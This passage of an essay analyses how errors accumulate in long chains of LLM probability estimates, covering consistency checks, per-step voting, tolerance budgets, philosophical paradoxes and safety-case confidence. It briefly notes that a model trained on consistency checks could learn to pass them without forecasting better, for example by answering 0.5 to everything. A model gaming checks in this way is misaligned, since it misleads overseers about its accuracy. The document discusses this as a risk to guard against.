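Trading on negation nearly eliminated inconsistency between claims and their negations, but it doubled the inconsistency on two-link chains and made the forecasts less accurate. This may be partly because it raised the estimates for compound questions more than those for simple ones. Conjunctions fell outside their Fréchet bounds in 65% of cases after trading, compared with 20% before.

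Trading on the law of total probability did much better, improving all ten checks and the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues still conclude that trading does not reliably improve accuracy or checks other than the ones it trades on, because the results vary so much between versions. The improvement may also come simply from using more answers per question, which reduces noise. Comparing the forecaster with a plain average of the same number of answers would test this.

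Models could also be trained to be consistent. Paleka and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for low scores on their checks, or training it to imitate the ArbitrageForecaster's output. They warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. For example, a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the checks for negation, rewording and total probability, though not the chain rule. Training would therefore need many different checks, and they propose using a second model to search for checks the first is likely to fail.

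### Voting at each step

If a step has a definite right answer, a system can run the step several times and take the most common answer. In 1956, John von Neumann used the same idea to show that a machine could compute reliably with unreliable parts if it carried each signal on many lines and repeatedly restored the majority value.

The number of votes needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Suppose each vote is wrong with probability 0.1. The majority can be wrong only if at least half the votes are wrong, which is at least 0.4 above the expected share. The probability of that is at most e^(−0.32n).

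By the union bound, the chance that the majority is wrong on any of s steps is at most s × e^(−0.32n). To keep it below 1%, we need

n ≥ ln(100s) / 0.32

For a million steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives 57.6, so 58 votes per step are enough. It gives 36 for a thousand steps and 80 for a billion, so making a chain ten times longer adds only about seven votes per step. The inequality also overestimates how many votes are needed, since an exact calculation for a million steps shows that 31 per step are enough.

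Most of those votes are unnecessary, because on most steps the first few already agree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, stop as soon as one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.9, a lead of nine votes gives a million-step chain a 99% chance of containing no errors. Reaching that lead takes about 11 votes per step on average.

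Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and made a separate call for every vote. Each call contained the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with one move and the position after it. It never saw its earlier replies, so it couldn't imitate its own mistakes as models did in the running-total experiment.

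The model got roughly one answer in a thousand wrong, so a single attempt without voting would have contained about a thousand errors. Under the formula, the whole run would have about a 35% chance of having no errors with a lead of two votes, and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

They also discarded replies that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens. Around 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, often because the reasoning became confused early and then kept returning to the same points.

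The votes have to come at each step. If a model with 90% accuracy per step attempted 100 steps in one reply, only about 27 replies in a million would be entirely right, and a vote between whole replies would almost never select one. The method therefore needs tasks that divide into small steps with recognisable right answers. The Towers of Hanoi is ideal for this, and the prompt also supplied the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues describe applying the method to open-ended planning as future work.

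### Errors that repeat

All these calculations assume that errors are independent from vote to vote. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of error on every vote, while the second always gets the same tenth of the steps wrong. Voting makes the first model almost perfect but doesn't help the second.

Voting can even make errors more likely. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning. Requiring a lead of nine cuts that to 2.5%. Just one such step in a million-step run would probably make the run fail.

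Meyerson and colleagues looked for repeated errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. This is weak evidence that errors don't repeat, because each run had only about ten errors. Even if one error in twenty recurred, the two runs would probably have had none in common. In the full puzzle, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds of reply reduced it.

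One step needed 18 votes. In some of the wrong replies, the model misread the list of disks on a peg, taking the bottom disk for the top one, and made an illegal move. Two of the three competing answers contained this move. The wrong votes were split between them only because the model wrote the resulting position in two different ways.

This kind of voting doesn't work for probability estimates because repeated answers rarely match exactly. A model might give 0.62 once and 0.64 the next time. A system can average the answers instead, which reduces noise but doesn't remove persistent inconsistency. Kotawala tested three of the smaller models with 8, 16 and then 32 answers per question. For claims and their negations, the average distance from coherence barely changed, at 0.143, 0.145 and 0.143.

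Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompt or using different models, so that the same error is less likely to recur. This helps if a mistake depends on a particular phrasing, but not if every wording and model leads to the same mistake.

### Agreement and accuracy

Kotawala also compared several repairs by accuracy alone, on the questions that Paleka and colleagues had collected:

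| Method | Brier score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of eight separate answers | 0.220 | |
| Projection | 0.208 | −5.5% |
| Recalibration | 0.185 | −15.9% |
| Recalibration, then projection | 0.182 | −17.4% |
| All linked questions in one prompt | 0.153 | −30.2% |

Recalibration adjusts a model's stated probabilities using a curve fitted to the outcomes of past questions. It adjusts each answer separately, so it can leave linked answers in conflict, but it improved accuracy about three times as much as projection did. Recalibration can correct a bias that all the answers share because it uses outcomes, whereas projection uses only the rules of probability. Applying projection after recalibration made the answers coherent but improved accuracy only slightly more.

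Putting the linked questions in one prompt worked best, perhaps because the model could compare the claims before estimating any of them. This is often impossible in a long chain, because later questions depend on earlier answers. Recalibration needs past questions with known outcomes, and a curve fitted to ordinary questions may be inaccurate for links with probabilities close to 1.

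## Whether the tolerance per step must tighten as the chain grows

None of these repairs removes every error, so anyone who builds a long chain has to decide how much error to accept at each link. Suppose we can tolerate an error of up to 0.05 in the probability of the whole chain. Whether the error allowed at each link must shrink as the chain grows depends on how the links' errors combine.

### Dividing a total allowance among the links

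The safest rule is to divide the total allowance of 0.05 equally among the links, which gives 0.005 each for ten links and 0.0005 each for a hundred. For full-history conditionals, this rule always keeps the product's error within the allowance, because changing numbers between 0 and 1 never changes their product by more than the sum of the sizes of the changes. The error can nearly reach the allowance when the links are almost certain. If ten links each have a true probability of 0.995, their product is 0.951, so a model that rounds each one up to 1 is off by 0.049. The error is much smaller for less certain links, such as ten at 0.9, where adding 0.005 to each raises the product by about 0.02.

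The rule also applies to inconsistency. If changing each of ten link estimates by at most 0.005 would make them match the direct answer, the residual is at most 0.05.

Applying the growth laws from earlier to the same allowance gives very different tolerances:

| How the errors combine | Tolerance per link, 10 links | Tolerance per link, 100 links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in the same direction, or unknown | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
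| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair | 0.011 | 0.0015 |
| Independent | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Each step passes on 80% of the old error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Each step enlarges the old error by 10% | 0.003 | 0.0000004 |

The tolerances for independent and correlated errors are standard deviations that keep the typical total error at 0.05. The total would still exceed 0.05 in about a third of chains. Keeping it within 0.05 in 95% of chains requires tolerances about half as large.

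With contraction, as in the model of the water plant's pump, the tolerance per step doesn't have to tighten as the chain grows. Old errors fade, so a new error of 0.01 at each step is acceptable at any length, even if all the new errors have the same direction. If they are independent, each can typically be 0.03.

Voting also allows a fixed tolerance, but for each vote instead of each step. Suppose each vote on a step is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the whole chain can fail at most 5% of the time. A majority of 7 votes per step is enough for 10 steps, 11 votes for 100 steps and 15 for 1,000. Single votes don't have to become more accurate as the chain grows, because each step can use more votes, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of the chain's length.

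### Testing which case applies

Designers can find out whether a model's errors share a direction by asking it questions with known probabilities and adding up the errors over 1, 4 and 16 links, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If the errors are independent, the typical total doubles each time, reaching four times the one-link error at 16 links. If every link has the same bias, the total at 16 links is 16 times the one-link error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, it is typically about six times. Jev's probabilities for three labels summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1, which suggests that its errors on those questions belong in the table's first row.

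To show that a chain contracts, designers would need to run the test described earlier, in which they change one estimate and track the change over later steps. If each step passes on 80% of the error, a change of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 after one step and about 0.01 after ten. They would also need to measure the new error each step adds, because contraction doesn't help much if that error is large. For small risks, a product of link probabilities doesn't count as contracting, because its relative error doesn't shrink.

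Designers can rely on voting only if each step has a definite right answer and repeated runs don't tend to make the same errors. If each run gets 10% of steps wrong and the errors are independent, two runs should both fail on about 1% of steps. If both fail on a much higher share, adding votes will reduce the error rate less than calculated.

For errors that don't expand, only the first row of the table is safe to rely on until such tests exist for a given system. But the tolerance doesn't need to tighten if nobody uses the estimate for the whole chain. When neighbouring pairs disagree slightly about a claim they share, a small correction can fix each disagreement separately, however long the chain is.

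### Six events before an accident

A total allowance of 0.05 makes sense when the answer is around 0.5, but not when the answer is a small risk. Suppose a chemical plant may operate only if its annual risk of a toxic release is below 0.001. A release requires six events in a row, from a stuck valve to a leak in the outer wall. A model estimates each event's probability at 0.3, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The product is 0.3⁶, or 0.00073, so the plant may operate.

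If the true probability of each event is one in three, the risk is 0.00137 and the plant should not operate. The risk reaches the limit when each event has a probability of 0.316, so underestimating each probability by only 1.6 percentage points can change the decision.

The limit is 1.37 times the model's estimate. For six links, that margin allows the model to understate each one by a factor of at most 1.37^(1/6), or 1.054. With the same total and the same limit, the factor shrinks as the number of links grows:

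| Links | Estimate for each link | Highest safe true value | Allowed factor | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 1.111 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 1.054 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0.548 | 0.562 | 1.027 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 1.013 | 1.0 |

Doubling the number of links halves the relative error allowed in each one. In percentage points, the tolerance rises and then falls as the chain grows, because each link in a longer chain must be more probable to give the same overall probability. The last column alone could therefore give the impression that 24 links need no more care than three, but the relative error allowed per link is one eighth as large.

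Percentage points are even more misleading for the chain as a whole. The estimated and true risks differ by 0.06 percentage points, so an error that reverses the decision would fall within an allowance of 5 percentage points. Even a true risk of 5%, fifty times the limit, would fall within it. For small risks, a tolerance should limit the ratio between the true and estimated values. Taking logarithms turns the product of the links' ratios into a sum, so designers can divide the total tolerance among the links.

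The margin is adequate if the errors are independent. With a typical error of about 5% per link, the product is typically off by about 13%, and the true risk would exceed the limit less than 1% of the time. It is less clear whether current models can meet the tolerance. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap in Potash's test, at 1.5 percentage points, which is about equal to the full tolerance for each of the six events. But a gap between two answers isn't the same as an error in one of them, and Potash's questions were not about industrial accidents.

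This assumes that each 0.3 is conditional on all the earlier events. If the six numbers were separate probabilities, the risk could be as high as 0.3, for example if one power cut causes all six events. Even exact estimates of the separate probabilities would not rule that out.

### Cutoffs that ignore length

The cutoffs in published consistency tests don't tighten with length in this way. Paleka and colleagues use the same profit cutoff of 0.01 for all ten of their rules, which they describe as a choice they had to make. Their noise measure partly accounts for length, because it allows for sampling noise in each product. But neither measure's cutoff depends on how much error a decision can tolerate.

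The profit measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1, but this doesn't help much with the chemical plant. Suppose a model puts the probability of a release at 0.00073 and the probability of no release at 0.99863, which implies a risk of 0.00137. The paper's formula gives this pair a score of about 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the cutoff and the same score as probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 for a claim and its negation. The implied risk would have to reach about 0.016, or 16 times the legal limit, before the pair failed the test.

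A tester can also easily tighten this cutoff by the wrong amount, because the score grows roughly with the square of the misfit. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation add up to 0.1 too much and score about 0.01. To allow each of ten links a tenth of the usual misfit, the tester would have to divide the cutoff by 100. Dividing it by 10 would reduce the allowed misfit only to about a third, which is enough if the errors are independent but not if they share a direction.

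A fixed cutoff can even become more lenient as estimates are added. Kotawala reported how many groups were more than 0.05 from the nearest coherent set, using the same distance as for projection. Under that cutoff, the probabilities for four outcomes can sum to as much as 1.10. For a hundred outcomes, they can sum to 1.50, because each probability needs only a tiny correction.

### The lottery and the preface

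Some systems might accept a claim as true once its probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, and then use it as a premise. The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, shows how this can lead to a contradiction. In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, so the system accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. If it also accepts whatever follows from these claims, it must accept that no ticket will win, although it knows that one will.

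No fixed threshold below 1 avoids the problem for every number of claims. At 0.99 it arises with 100 tickets, and at 0.999999 with a million. Adams and Levine take the paradox as proof that a valid inference can lead from very probable premises to a conclusion that is "totally improbable". They add that people who reason from only two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach such a conclusion.

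The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, concerns an author who has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. If the book has 300 claims, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 0.05. If she should believe anything that is at least 0.95 likely, she should believe every claim in the book and also that at least one of them is false. For the whole book to meet that threshold, each claim could have at most about a 1 in 5,800 chance of being false.

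In the lottery, one of the accepted claims must be false, but the author's claims may all be true, so a system could accept them all without running into a contradiction. Its only warning would be the low probability that they are all true, which it can't estimate if it has discarded the probabilities of the individual claims.

Kyburg replied by giving up closure under conjunction, the rule that anyone who accepts two claims must also accept that both are true. The philosopher Richard Foley also rejects the rule. He thinks the author can rationally believe each claim and the preface, even though these beliefs can't all be true together.

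The main objection to giving up closure is that beliefs are useful mainly because people can combine them. An investigator who accepts that the valve was shut and that the pump was running wants to conclude that both were true. Combining beliefs does little harm in short arguments, because two claims with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of at least 0.90. But the loss adds up, so the investigator can't go on combining them indefinitely. Without closure, a chain of any length can keep the same tolerance for each link, but this provides no assurance about the whole chain, whose probability someone must estimate separately.

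Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief keeps closure and drops the fixed threshold. In its basic form, a belief is stable if its probability stays above one half after the person learns anything compatible with it. The belief that ticket 7 will lose fails this test, because learning that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8 is compatible with ticket 7 losing but lowers the probability that it loses to one half. If the only question is whether ticket 7 wins, ticket 8 winning isn't treated as a separate possibility, and the belief can be stable. What a person may believe therefore depends on which possibilities they distinguish.

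This dependence causes problems in long chains. Suppose a set of independent claims each have a probability of 0.95. With 13 claims, the probability that all are true is 0.513, so a reasoner can hold a stable belief in every claim and in their conjunction. A fourteenth claim lowers the joint probability to 0.488, and then the reasoner can't hold a stable belief in any of the fourteen. Every combination with exactly one false claim is equally likely, so under the theory the reasoner can't rule out some of these combinations and keep others. To avoid this with n claims, each claim's probability of being false must stay below about 0.69/n, which is 0.05 for 13 claims and 0.007 for 100.

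The tolerance for each link can stay fixed if we give up closure, but it has to tighten if we keep both closure and stability. Stability may be hard for language models to achieve even for single beliefs. In the experiment by Dies and colleagues, beliefs stayed above the threshold under only 71 to 88% of the added conditions, while Leitgeb's theory requires them to stay above it under every compatible condition.

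### Adding up doubts in safety cases

Engineers face the same problem when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The main claim rests on layers of subclaims and finally on evidence. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing and assessing such arguments, has included a calculation called the sum of doubts. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The doubt about the main claim is at most the sum of the doubts about everything it rests on, again by the union bound. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes the calculation as sound but often very conservative.

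Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on three subclaims:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within another five days;
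- the system goes offline within one further day.

The argument had seven components, including the assumptions behind these subclaims. Barrett and colleagues gave each component an illustrative confidence level between 0.6 and 0.9. The doubts added up to 1.5, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim was 0. Multiplying the confidence levels instead, which assumes that the components are independent, gave 0.17.

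Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each of the seven components would need for this one claim to reach 95%. If all seven are equal, each needs 99.29% under the sum of doubts and 99.27% under the product. They expect such levels to be extremely difficult to reach for claims about AI systems, and the seven components were only a small part of a complete safety case. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

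The two methods agree so closely because doubts don't cancel, even when they are independent. A doubt is the probability that a component is false, so it can't be negative, and every new doubt about a component the argument needs makes the whole argument less certain. Independent estimation errors grow more slowly because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The sum of the doubts is exact only when no two components can be false together, as in the lottery. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it is exact when the doubts are independent. For seven independent doubts that add up to 0.05, the chance that at least one component is false is slightly lower, at 0.049.

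In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby also deal with length when they classify the doubts that remain at the end of an assessment. They call a doubt minor if it is acceptable alone but many like it might not be. Their example is a program that checks software automatically and leaves some cases for people to review. Of such doubts, they write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". If each had a 0.001 chance of hiding a serious fault, ten would add at most 0.01 to the risk and a hundred at most 0.1.

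### Is the sum of doubts too conservative?

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts or the product for general use. Both methods almost always give the main claim of a large argument a very low confidence, and they largely leave out how the argument works. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough safety case can score worse simply because it lists more claims. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

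The new method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims support the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas for three subclaims with confidence levels of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence | Must the tolerance tighten with more subclaims? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All are necessary, relation unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 | Yes |
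| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 | Yes |
| Each builds on the earlier ones | Chain rule, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the later links | 0.76 | Yes |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Weighted average | 0.87 | No |
| Each is an independent check of the same claim | Product of doubts | 0.997 | No, it can loosen |

Independent checks give the largest improvement. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and a separate analysis gives 90%, the doubts of 0.05 and 0.10 multiply to 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. With three such checks, each could have a doubt of 0.37 and the combined doubt would still be about 0.05.

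This depends on the checks being independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that assessors are 90% confident of that, and multiply 99.5% by 0.9 to get 89.5%. That seems too low, because testing alone provides more. Even if the two checks overlap completely, 95% confidence remains, so the law of total probability gives at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 99%.

The weighted average suits an argument in which one of several situations will occur and each subclaim covers one of them. But if a system will face 100 independent hazards and has a 0.95 chance of being able to handle each one, the average is 0.95, while the chance that it can handle them all is only 0.006. Using the average here would hide the need for a tighter tolerance.

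Defenders of the sum of doubts can reply that it is the only formula in the table that assumes nothing about how the subclaims are related. A result of 0 means only that the separate confidence levels guarantee nothing about the whole, not that the system is unsafe. The sum is also hardly conservative when the total doubt is small, as the figures of 99.29% and 99.27% show. It becomes very conservative only when the components are too doubtful to support a strong conclusion without further information about how they are related.

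The calculation can still be useful when the total is too low to guide a decision. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides on a software tool for Assurance 2.0, uses the numbers only to find weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and assess remaining risks. Many practitioners doubt that such numbers are useful at all. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

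Bloomfield and Rushby also applied their new method to the seven-day example. Each subclaim there assumes that the previous step succeeded, so they used the chain rule and multiplied the confidence levels of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. The result, 0.218, is the same as the old product for these three subclaims, but the multiplication no longer requires an assumption of independence. For a chain in which every link is necessary, the new method therefore leaves the tolerance as tight as before.

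But the links in this example aren't all necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby call the product exact, and it is exact for the probability that all three steps meet their deadlines. The claim, though, is only that the steps take no more than seven days in total. If detection takes two days, the update three and the shutdown one, the first subclaim is false but the system still goes offline on the sixth day. If the argument were about the total delay, such outcomes would count as successes, and more doubt about each step could be acceptable.
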